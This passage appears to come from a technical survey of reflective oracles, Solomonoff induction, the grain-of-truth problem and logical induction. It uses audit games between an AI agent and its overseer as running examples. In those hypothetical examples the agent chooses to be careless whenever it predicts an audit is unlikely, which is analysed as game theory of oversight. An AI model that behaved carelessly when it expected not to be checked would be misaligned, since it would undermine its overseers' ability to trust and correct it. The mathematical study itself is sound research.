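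The original question about topological spaces was still open at the time. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, answers it negatively for the usual topology on spaces of functions. Lawvere's proof constructs a fixed point directly from the map it assumes, but no general construction of this kind exists for Brouwer's theorem. The map would therefore have to contain information that McCallum argues it cannot. This result does not affect Eisenstat's version, where the oracle supplies the missing information.

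### The objection that the oracle is only assumed

The obvious objection is that Fallenstein and colleagues assume the reflective oracle that makes mutual prediction possible, without showing how to build it. Leike and colleagues note that the original existence proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, and that no reflective oracle is computable. An actual overseer has no oracle to consult, so the theory gives it no method for predicting an agent.

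Fallenstein and colleagues reply that theories of rational choice already assume reasoners with unlimited computing power, and that these theories are useful as a first approximation. Earlier models of such reasoners failed when two of them interacted. A model that handles this case can help separate the effects of limited computing power from the effects of being part of the world.

Later work also brings reflective oracles closer to what actual programs can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, with no bound on how long this takes. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable variants that answer questions only about programs that finish quickly enough.

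These replies don't remove a second assumption, that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. In the self-fulfilling case, one reflective oracle may predict approval and deference, and another may predict neither. If the agent consulted the first and the overseer consulted the second, the agent would defer, the overseer would withhold approval, and both predictions would be wrong.

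## Learning with a reflective oracle

In the games described so far, each agent's model of the world contained the other agents' actual programs. An agent without its overseer's program must infer the overseer's behaviour from what it observes. A Bayesian agent does this by assigning a prior probability to each hypothesis on a list and updating these probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual guarantees require the list to include the true hypothesis. This is hard to arrange if the overseer learns in the same way, because the list must then include overseers as complex as the agent itself.

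### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit of a sequence with a weighted mixture of programs that generate bits. A hypothesis whose shortest description is K bits long has weight 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The mixture dominates every hypothesis, meaning it gives any history at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A forecast that gave probability p to what happened has a log loss of −log₂ p bits, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with K = 10 by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If one of the hypotheses is true and never stops producing bits, the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities. AIXI applies the same kind of mixture to environments that respond to the agent's actions.

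### Why a universal predictor falls outside its own class

Suppose an agent forecasts every day whether its overseer will audit. A contrarian overseer runs a copy of the agent's predictor and audits if and only if the forecast chance of an audit is at most 1/2. If the predictor is computable, so is the overseer. But the overseer does the opposite of the forecast every day, so the predictor never learns to predict it. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

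Kusum describes where Solomonoff's construction meets this limit. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, so Solomonoff induction also admits programs that may stop producing output, whose probabilities form semimeasures. A program can list all of these. Solomonoff's mixture of them is itself a semimeasure of this kind, because a program can approximate its probabilities from below. But a forecast is the probability of the history with the next bit added, divided by the probability of the history alone. As the lower bounds on both numbers rise, their ratio can move up or down. The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable, and a world that contains an agent acting on them is generally not among the hypotheses.

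A stronger oracle with deterministic answers does not help, for the same reason that a halting device does not help the players in Matching Pennies. An agent could compute the forecasts with such an oracle, but an overseer could use the oracle too. Once the hypotheses include such overseers, the agent again cannot compute the new mixture's forecasts with that oracle. Kusum notes that the same problem recurs at every level of oracle strength.

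### How completion closes the class

Completion by a reflective oracle turns a list of all the programs that use the oracle into a list of proper probability distributions, which a program with the oracle can compute to any precision. In 2016, Leike and colleagues constructed a predictor that belongs to this class of distributions and dominates it, and Wyeth and colleagues refined the construction.

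Let S(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the completed programs give to a history x. With weights such as 2⁻ᴷ, a program can approximate S only from below, so ratios of its values cause the same difficulty as before. The construction avoids this with a program Q that divides by its own completed probability:

1. Q has access to its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem. Given a history x, it asks the oracle about its own forecasts for the earlier bits and multiplies them to get q(x), the probability that its completed version gives to x.
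2. Q returns the next bit b with probability S(xb)/q(x), where xb is the history x followed by b. It can do this because it knows q(x) to any precision and can approximate S(xb) from below. If the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever.
3. The oracle completes Q. Completion never lowers a probability, so the completed forecast for b is at least S(xb)/q(x). Multiplying both sides by q(x) gives q(xb) ≥ S(xb).

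The completed version of Q therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member of it. The same inequality, applied one bit earlier, ensures that the two probabilities in step 2 add up to at most 1. There is no infinite regress because Q never simulates itself and makes queries only about shorter histories.

The class now includes a program for the contrarian overseer, which queries the oracle on whether the predictor's chance of an audit is above 1/2 and audits only if the answer is no. Since the predictor dominates this program, its forecasts must converge to the overseer's actual probabilities. Whenever the forecast is above or below 1/2, the overseer's action is certain and the forecast is wrong by more than 1/2. So with probability 1, the forecast is exactly 1/2 every day from some day on. The oracle then answers at random, and the chance of an audit approaches 1/2.

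Leike and colleagues also show that a program with the oracle can act optimally in any environment in the class. Because rewards are bounded and later rewards count for less, the program can estimate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead. It then uses the oracle to compare the actions, as the agent of Fallenstein and colleagues does. The reflective version of AIXI, which acts optimally according to the mixture, is therefore one of the agents that its own hypotheses cover. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

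### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs, so the grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

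A class that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium has the property, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player uses a grim trigger. A player with the strategy gₜ cooperates until round t or until someone defects, and then defects forever. The class of grim triggers also includes g∞, which defects only after a defection. Suppose a player has a prior over which of these strategies the opponent uses. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect in every later round, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the player should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon. This plan is a grim trigger, so the class contains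 a best response to every prior. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

The example is fragile because, as Leike and colleagues point out, adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys the property. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating again, but no grim trigger strategy does this. Enlarging the class leads to more complex best responses, which the class must then also contain.

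The strategies that programs can carry out with a given reflective oracle form a much larger class with the property. It contains every computable strategy, and the results above show that it also contains best responses to mixtures over the whole class. Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues prove three results for players who know progressively less:

| What the players know | How they choose actions | Result |
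|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's programs | Best response to the others' strategies | An exact Nash equilibrium, even after histories that never occur |
| Their own payoffs in a repeated game, and everyone's past actions | Best response to a mixture over the whole class | With probability 1, play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium |
| Only their own past actions, observations and rewards | Thompson sampling, described below | The chance that each player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1 |

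All three require bounded rewards, finitely many actions, a game that a program can compute (in some versions with the oracle's help), and a computable rule for discounting later rewards. They also require every player to use the same oracle.

### Known repeated games

The result for known repeated games is the direct answer to Kalai and Lehrer. In these games, the same round repeats forever, and each player sees what the others did. Each player's beliefs about different opponents must be independent, but players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Leike and colleagues had stated that every player must know the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues show that this is unnecessary and give a proof that the earlier paper lacked.

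In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. By the same reasoning, in the self-defeating case the overseer's chance of auditing approaches 1/4 and the agent's chance of being careless approaches 1/2. As before, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers at ties, since a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and so has no direct reason to randomise. In the self-fulfilling case, the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the parties reach.

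Earlier work had suggested that results like this were impossible. John Nachbar proved that in games such as Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
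- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class fails the third condition. Suppose all the programs are numbered, and a strategy S uses the oracle in round t to predict what program t would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program t, so in round t it takes an action that S never takes in that round.

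Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players almost never randomise. In Matching Pennies, they then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that almost all such changes involve numbers that no program in their setting could compute. They add that the oracle can create ties through the players' beliefs. Each player's mixture includes programs that never halt, and how the oracle completes them can shift the mixture's probabilities until two actions have equal value. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the equilibrium depend on how the oracle completes programs that never produce any output.

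### Unknown games

If the players must also learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they will approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players play Matching Pennies without knowing the game or that there is another player. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and wins two rounds in three. The other always plays heads and wins one in three. The second player could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but believes that any change of policy will almost certainly lead to zero reward forever. The first player has a similar belief. Neither ever deviates, so neither sees evidence against its belief. The players never approach an equilibrium, even though both priors give positive probability to the true environment.

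Such priors, which Leike and colleagues call dogmatic, are a problem because a Bayesian agent experiments only when it expects to benefit. Thompson sampling forces more exploration. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again, so it sometimes tests possibilities it considers unlikely. Each stretch lasts until the rewards after it carry only a small fraction of the weight that remained when it began. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, this takes 22 rounds for a fraction of 0.1 and 44 for 0.01. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the stretches get longer.

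Wyeth and colleagues prove the convergence result for priors whose weights add up to 1 and can be computed to any precision by a program with the oracle. Solomonoff's weights meet neither condition in general, and sampling an environment from them might never finish. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would add up to 1. The equilibrium is also weaker than the one for players who know each other's programs, because players who learn only from experience may respond badly after histories that never occur.

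The shared oracle is the hardest assumption to defend. Wyeth and colleagues say they do not see how to justify it for players in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption matters less if only the agent uses the oracle, because the class contains every computable strategy, so the agent still learns to predict a computable overseer that does not use an oracle.

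### An oracle for the mixture itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds the learner into the oracle. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe that includes the agent. Given a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, the reflective universal inductor (RUI) oracle reports whether a mixture over programs assigns probability greater than p to the next bit being b. These programs may query the same oracle. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when the probability equals p.

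For example, suppose the contrarian overseer's program has a weight of 0.9 after some history, and the other programs contribute 0.08 to the chance of an audit, whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle answers "yes, above 1/2" with probability x, the mixture's chance of an audit is 0.9(1 − x) + 0.08. At x = 0 this is 0.98, so the oracle should have answered yes. At x = 1 it is 0.08, so the oracle should have answered no. The only consistent value is x = 8/15, which makes the mixture's chance exactly 1/2 and the overseer's own chance of auditing 7/15.

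A reflective oracle answers questions about individual programs, and the mixture has to be constructed from its answers. It therefore treats programs that never halt differently from a reflective universal inductor. Suppose a mixture contains a program with weight 0.6 that returns 1, a program with weight 0.3 that returns 0, and a program with weight 0.1 that runs forever. A reflective oracle must assign the last program's weight to 0 or 1 or divide it between them, so the mixture's probability of a 1 can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. A reflective universal inductor assigns probability 0.6 to 1 and 0.3 to 0 and leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned. The unassigned probability can stand for the possibility that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. The inductor's treatment is closer to Solomonoff's original theory, although the difference matters little for long-run prediction if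 the true universe always produces another bit.

The paper proves that a suitable oracle exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below and that gives each program a positive weight. It does not establish that the oracle is unique for a given prior. It also proves that in any universe in the class, the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1.

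These results require each program to calculate, before producing each bit and without consulting the oracle, how many questions it may ask. The program can still estimate a probability closely, since ten questions of a binary search narrow it down to an interval of length 1/1,024. But exact planning over an unlimited future may take infinitely many questions, so the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and accept a small error. They can reduce this error over time by looking further ahead. Universes that contain these agents remain in the class. All agents using the same RUI oracle must also share one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle supports agents with different priors.

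### Learning part of a pattern

All these convergence results assume that some hypothesis correctly describes the whole environment. But an agent's environment may follow a computable rule only in part. In the grounded case, the overseer audits if and only if the log contains an error. Suppose each day adds two bits to a sequence, the first for whether there is an error and the second for whether there is an audit. Every even-numbered bit then repeats the bit before it, but the errors may follow no computable pattern. Such a rule is an incomplete model, because it constrains some predictions and leaves others open.

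Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even the rule that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Kusum reports a construction by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits. The even-numbered bits still follow the rule, but the predictor infinitely often gives the correct bit a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. A normalised version of the predictor, whose forecasts always add up to 1, does learn every deterministic computable rule of this kind.

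Kusum proves that the reflective predictor succeeds, using a comparison argument:

1. Construct a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and is certain that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before.
2. A program with the oracle can compute these forecasts, so the hypothesis belongs to the class and the predictor dominates it.
3. The hypothesis can therefore beat the predictor by at most D bits of log loss in total, where D is the length of a description of the rule plus a constant.

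On a sequence that obeys the rule, the hypothesis and the predictor make the same forecasts for every odd-numbered bit. For an even-numbered bit, the predictor's log loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at least one bit whenever the predictor gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 or less. This can happen at most D times, and the predictor's probability for the correct value approaches 1. The argument fails at step 2 for Solomonoff's original predictor, because a hypothesis that copies its forecasts may not be in its hypothesis class.

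The same method works for rules that give only a range. Suppose a computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound on the chance that the next bit is 1, for every possible history. Let dₜ be the distance from the predictor's forecast in round t to the permitted range, or 0 if the forecast is inside it. Under any probability distribution that respects the bounds, computable or not, the expected value of the sum satisfies

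2 E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + ⋯] ≤ D ln 2.

Here D is again the length of a description of the bounds plus a constant. To prove this, Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value. The true probability is also in the permitted range, so each move reduces the expected log loss by at least 2dₜ² nats. The total reduction cannot exceed D ln 2.

The forecasts therefore approach the permitted range with probability 1. If D is 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. So an agent can learn that its overseer audits at least 90% of the time after an error, even if it has no correct theory of when errors occur. Vanessa Kosoy had earlier constructed a forecaster that converges to incomplete models of a more general kind. Kusum's result covers only computable bounds of this form, but it applies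 to the universal predictor itself and limits its total error.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen. Bayesian forecasters are calibrated with probability 1 according to their own beliefs, but this guarantee may not hold if those beliefs are wrong. Kusum proves a form of calibration for the reflective predictor that holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses in response to its forecasts. Logical inductors have related properties.

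The proof again compares the predictor with a hypothesis that adjusts its forecasts. Suppose the predictor keeps forecasting a 1 with probability 0.7, but only 60% of these bits are 1. A hypothesis that replaces 0.7 with 0.6 lowers log loss by about 0.033 bits per forecast on average, or more than 320 bits over 10,000 forecasts. If the error persisted, the total reduction would grow without limit, but dominance bounds it by a constant. The error must therefore disappear if such forecasts continue forever.

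More precisely, let a computable function assign each forecast a weight between 0 and 1 based on its value. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between the outcomes and the forecasts approaches 0. Such a function is always continuous, so weights that select a range such as 0.65 to 0.75 must fade out gradually at its edges. A sharp cut-off would require deciding whether a forecast is exactly 0.75, which a program cannot always do.

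This restriction allows the predictor to remain calibrated even against a deterministic contrarian, whose next bit is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The contrarian does not randomise at ties, so a forecast of 1/2 would not match its true probabilities. But every forecast above 0.51 is followed by a 0, and every forecast below 0.49 by a 1. Calibration allows only finitely many such errors, so the forecasts converge to 1/2. The predictor never learns what the contrarian will do next, but its average forecast matches the average outcome in the long run.

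### Recovering the whole class from one predictor

Kusum's comparison arguments rely on the class containing every hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts. Dominance alone does not guarantee the converse, that every hypothesis in the class is computable from the forecasts. For any distribution that gives every history a positive probability, Kusum constructs another that stays within a factor of 2 of it but is not computable from it.

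A modified predictor does have the converse property. Kusum stores the forecasts of all the hypotheses at the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, one for each pair of hypothesis and situation. If the hypothesis assigns probability p to a 1 in that situation, the modified predictor assigns 1/3 + p/3 to a 1 at the corresponding history. For p = 0.6 this is 0.533…, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. None of these histories is the beginning of another, so any sequence passes through at most one of them, and at most one forecast along it changes. The modified predictor gives every history at least a third of its original probability, so it still dominates the whole class.

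To recover a hypothesis, a program may have to look up forecasts for histories that never happen. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already has the converse property and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

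## Logical induction and beliefs that change from day to day

A reflective oracle gives consistent answers to every question at once, but no program can compute one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ideal reasoner that a program can implement. The reasoner revises its probabilities every day, and on any given day they may be inconsistent. The only requirement is that no efficient gambler can turn its errors into unlimited profit.

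The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7, and a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same problem arises for an agent that has its overseer's complete program. The program and its input determine the overseer's decision, so a consistent agent would have to know the decision without running the program. A reasoner with limited time cannot do this, but it can meet the standard of not losing money forever to opponents whose time is also limited.

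Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability with a similar argument. Someone whose probabilities break these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that this standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookmaker's computing time too. They designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and found it also had ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted, including calibration and accurate beliefs about itself.

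*Math for AI safety* recommends logical induction for an agent that meets an unfamiliar program. FairBot can only search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while a logical inductor can assign a probability to cooperation before anyone has found one.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

The theory describes a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of $0.75 means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% and will buy or sell shares at that price.

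A deductive process is a program that lists more and more proved sentences. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence listed so far true.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices through day n. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

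Garrabrant and colleagues give this example of a day's trade:

| Sentence | Price | Trade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | Buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | Sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | Sell 1 share | −$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Before the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2", that sentence is false in some plausible worlds. In the worst of them, the trader's four shares are worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so it loses $6.47. After the listing, the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world. The trader then gains $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

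If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this every day. Its losses could come only from the days before the listing, and its gains would grow forever. A trader exploits a market if its net worth, across every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

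A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader that buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 pays $5. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The criterion therefore penalises inconsistent prices even for sentences that can't be proved or disproved.

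### Finding each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List the traders. Each entry on the list is a program with a polynomial time limit. If the program does not produce a valid strategy in time, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on the list.
2. Limit their budgets. For every trader and every whole number b, create a version that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than $b in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so its version with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades.
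3. Combine them. Multiply the trades of the k-th trader with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and add everything up. Only the first n traders take part on day n. The combined trader can lose at most $2 in total, so if any one version gained without limit, the combined trader would too.
4. Set the prices. Find prices for day n at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Step 4 limits the combined trader's total gain to less than $1, so that trader doesn't exploit the market. By step 3, no efficient trader does either.

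In step 4, the trades and prices depend on each other. To find suitable prices, the proof uses a function that adds the number of shares bought to each sentence's price, or subtracts the number sold, and then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Trading strategies are continuous, so this function is too, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, the function leaves prices unchanged, so the combined trader can buy a share only at a price of $1 and sell one only at a price of $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

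Suppose the combined trader trades only one sentence, and at price x it buys 4(0.8 − x) shares, or sells if this number is negative. The fixed point is 0.8, where it does nothing. Repeating the adjustment would not find this price. From 0.79, the price would move to 0.83, 0.71 and 1, then alternate between 0.2 and 1 forever. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices one after another until one passes the test in step 4. At 0.79, the trader buys 0.04 shares and can gain $0.0084, so this price passes on day 6, when the limit is 1/64, but fails on day 7, when the limit is 1/128.

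The search always ends because the combined trader trades finitely many sentences each day and some rational prices close to the exact fixed point pass the test. Each list of prices can be checked in finite time, since only finitely many combinations of truth values matter. The existence proof for reflective oracles requires a fixed point with infinitely many entries, covering every program and threshold at once. A logical inductor needs only a finite, approximate fixed point for the current day's traders, and the next day it solves a new problem with a new trader and perhaps new sentences.

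Each sentence's price still converges to a limit over time. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least $0.20 each time. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, had used a similar method for events whose outcomes arrive one at a time. If a gambler's stake depends continuously on the forecast, the forecaster can choose a forecast at which the stake is zero or, if there is none, a forecast of 0 or 1 at which the gambler cannot win. Logical induction applies the idea to infinitely many logically related sentences, some of which nobody will ever prove or refute.

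### Learning patterns before proving them

A logical inductor can give theorems prices near 1 long before the deductive process lists them. Suppose an overseer's program always approves, rejects or escalates a case, but there is no general proof of this and the program takes an enormous time to run. Let the n-th sentence state that the program does one of these three things on case n. Each sentence is easy to write and can be proved by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the n-th sentence on day n then tends to 1, however long the program takes. Otherwise a trader could profit repeatedly by buying shares when the price was too low and waiting for the proofs.

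If no efficient program can predict the answers, the prices instead follow how often each answer occurs. For example, for digits of π too far along to predict efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% and stays near there until the inductor has the resources to compute the digit.

Calibration is harder to guarantee, because a trader may have to make many bets before it learns the result of the first. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner that cannot predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each cluster is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the share of sentences so far that are true rises above 90% after a true cluster and falls below 10% after a false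 one.

Their calibration theorem allows for this. It applies to the days when the price of that day's sentence is between, say, 0.75 and 0.85, with days near the edges counting for less. If the total weight of these days grows without limit, the proportion of true sentences among them comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often, and if the proportion converges, its limit is in the range.

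A stronger result holds if the sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each one is true before the inductor has to price the next. The average difference between price and truth then tends to zero. Kusum's reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence partly because it receives each bit before forecasting the next.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so the language can contain sentences about its prices. Suppose that, in some easily written sequence of sentences, the n-th has a price of 0.72 on day n. Then the sentence "today's price of the n-th sentence is above 0.7" is true, and its own price on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If the n-th sentence's price is 0.68 instead, the price of the sentence about it tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any range of prices, except within a small margin at its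 ends that may shrink towards zero as the days pass.

The inductor can also estimate its own prices. On day n, it computes the expected value of an unknown number between 0 and 1 by averaging the prices of the sentences that the number is above 0, above 1/n, above 2/n and so on. The difference between the price of the n-th sentence on day n and that day's expected value for this price tends to zero as n grows. These results hold only in the limit, whereas the probabilistic reflection principle holds exactly and at once for a suitable assignment of probabilities.

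Similar results cover the inductor's future prices. If someone knows tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, they should already believe it today. For a logical inductor, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches, as n grows, the price it expects that day to give the sentence on a chosen later day.

The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor develops a form of trust in its own later reasoning. Roughly, the probability it gives a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 0.95, will eventually be at least about 0.95, even if its current unconditional probability is low.

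The condition has to be gradual, with more weight as the later price rises above 0.95, because the theorem would otherwise be false. An example is the sentence "my price on that later day will be below 0.5", which is false if its later price is 0.5 or more. A logical inductor therefore gives it a probability close to 0 under the sharp condition that the later price will be exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 under the condition that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5.

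### The liar sequence

For a fixed rational number p between 0 and 1, let the n-th liar sentence state that its own price on day n is below p. If the price is below p, the sentence is true and its shares are worth more than they cost. Otherwise, the sentence is false and its shares are worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th liar sentence on day n tends to p.

If p = 0.8 and the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a whole share at 0.79 or below, a fraction of a share between 0.79 and 0.8, and nothing at 0.8 or above. Every sentence it bought would be true, so it would gain more than $0.20 per share. By waiting for the deductive process to confirm each sentence before betting on another, it could limit its losses and exploit the market. If the price were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, another trader could profit by selling. The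 same argument works for any distance from 0.8, however small.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you how likely this claim is to be true: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that it is true, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability falls and makes it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability gets so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

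The theorem doesn't determine the price or the truth value on any particular day. If the liar sentence for day 1,000 has a price of 0.7999 on that day, the sentence is true, and its price later rises to 1 as the deductive process proves it. If the price is instead 0.8 or slightly higher, the sentence is false and its price later falls to 0. The prices that converge to 0.8 are those of a different liar sentence each day, each taken on the day the sentence refers to.

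The theorem implies that the proportion of true liar sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, and that if the proportion converges, it converges to 80%. It doesn't imply that 80% of the first million are true. The result for widely spaced sentences guarantees convergence if we look only at days far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each price before the next bet.

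A reflective oracle handles the liar program differently. There the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers at random. A logical inductor calculates a definite price for the liar sentence, which is either true or false, but an efficient trader whose trades vary continuously with prices cannot profit without limit from the gap between the price and the truth value.

### The three cases

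These results apply if an agent and its overseer both act each day on the same logical inductor's prices. Each party's action is then a fact about a program, and the inductor can price that fact like any other.

In the grounded case, suppose an efficient program can determine whether the log for day n shows an error. The price of "the overseer audits on day n" on that day then tends to 1 if the log shows an error and to 0 if it doesn't. If the agent double-checks whenever this price is above 1/2, the theorem about the inductor's own prices implies that the price of "the agent double-checks on day n" also tends to 1 or 0. Both results follow directly from theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues. If reading the log takes too long and errors look random, with a rate of 10%, the price of an audit stays near 0.1, so the agent doesn't double-check even on days when the log shows an error.

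Garrabrant and colleagues' proof for the liar sequence extends to the self-fulfilling case, which they do not analyse. Suppose the overseer approves if the price of deference is above 1/2, and the agent defers if the price of approval is above 1/2. If the price of deference stays clearly above 1/2 on infinitely many days, the overseer approves on those days, so the price of approval must approach 1. The agent then defers, so the price of deference must also approach 1. If the price of deference stays clearly below 1/2, both prices must approach 0. The only other possibility is that both approach 1/2. The argument does not determine which of these three outcomes occurs, and it does not rule out moving from one to another over time.

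The audit game also requires extending the proof. The agent is careless if a, the price of an audit on day n, is below 1/4, and the overseer audits if c, the price of carelessness on day n, is above 1/2.

- If a were clearly below 1/4 on infinitely many days, the agent would be careless on those days, so c would approach 1. The overseer would then audit, so a would approach 1, a contradiction.
- If a were clearly above 1/4 on infinitely many days, the agent would be careful, so c would approach 0. The overseer would not audit, so a would approach 0, again a contradiction.
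- So a tends to 1/4. If c were clearly above 1/2 on infinitely many days, the overseer would audit and a would approach 1. If it were clearly below 1/2, a would approach 0. So c tends to 1/2.

The prices therefore converge to the probabilities of the Nash equilibrium, whereas the least fixed point gave ⊥. But the parties do not randomise, because each day the rules determine both actions from whether each price is above, below or at its threshold. If the frequencies of audits and carelessness converge, they converge to 1/4 and 1/2, but these results do not guarantee that the two actions are independent, which an equilibrium requires.

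This affects the payoffs. At the equilibrium, the agent and the overseer each average −1. If every audit happened to catch a careless agent, the agent would average −1.5 and the overseer −0.75. If no audit did, the agent would average −0.5 and the overseer −1.25. The frequencies of audits and carelessness are the same in all three cases.

The argument also relies on both parties using the same market. Suppose the agent and the overseer each had their own logical inductor. The agent would still be careless whenever its price for an audit was below 1/4, but traders in the overseer's market would not see that price and might be unable to work it out in time, so the overseer's price for carelessness would not have to approach 1. With reflective oracles too, reaching the equilibrium depends on something both parties share.

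Prices alone also do not determine actions, and the thresholds here come from the game's payoffs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a related criterion for choices, which requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate.

### How long the guarantees take

An overseer needs good predictions by a particular date, but logical induction doesn't guarantee them by any date. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A market could therefore have absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the logical induction criterion.

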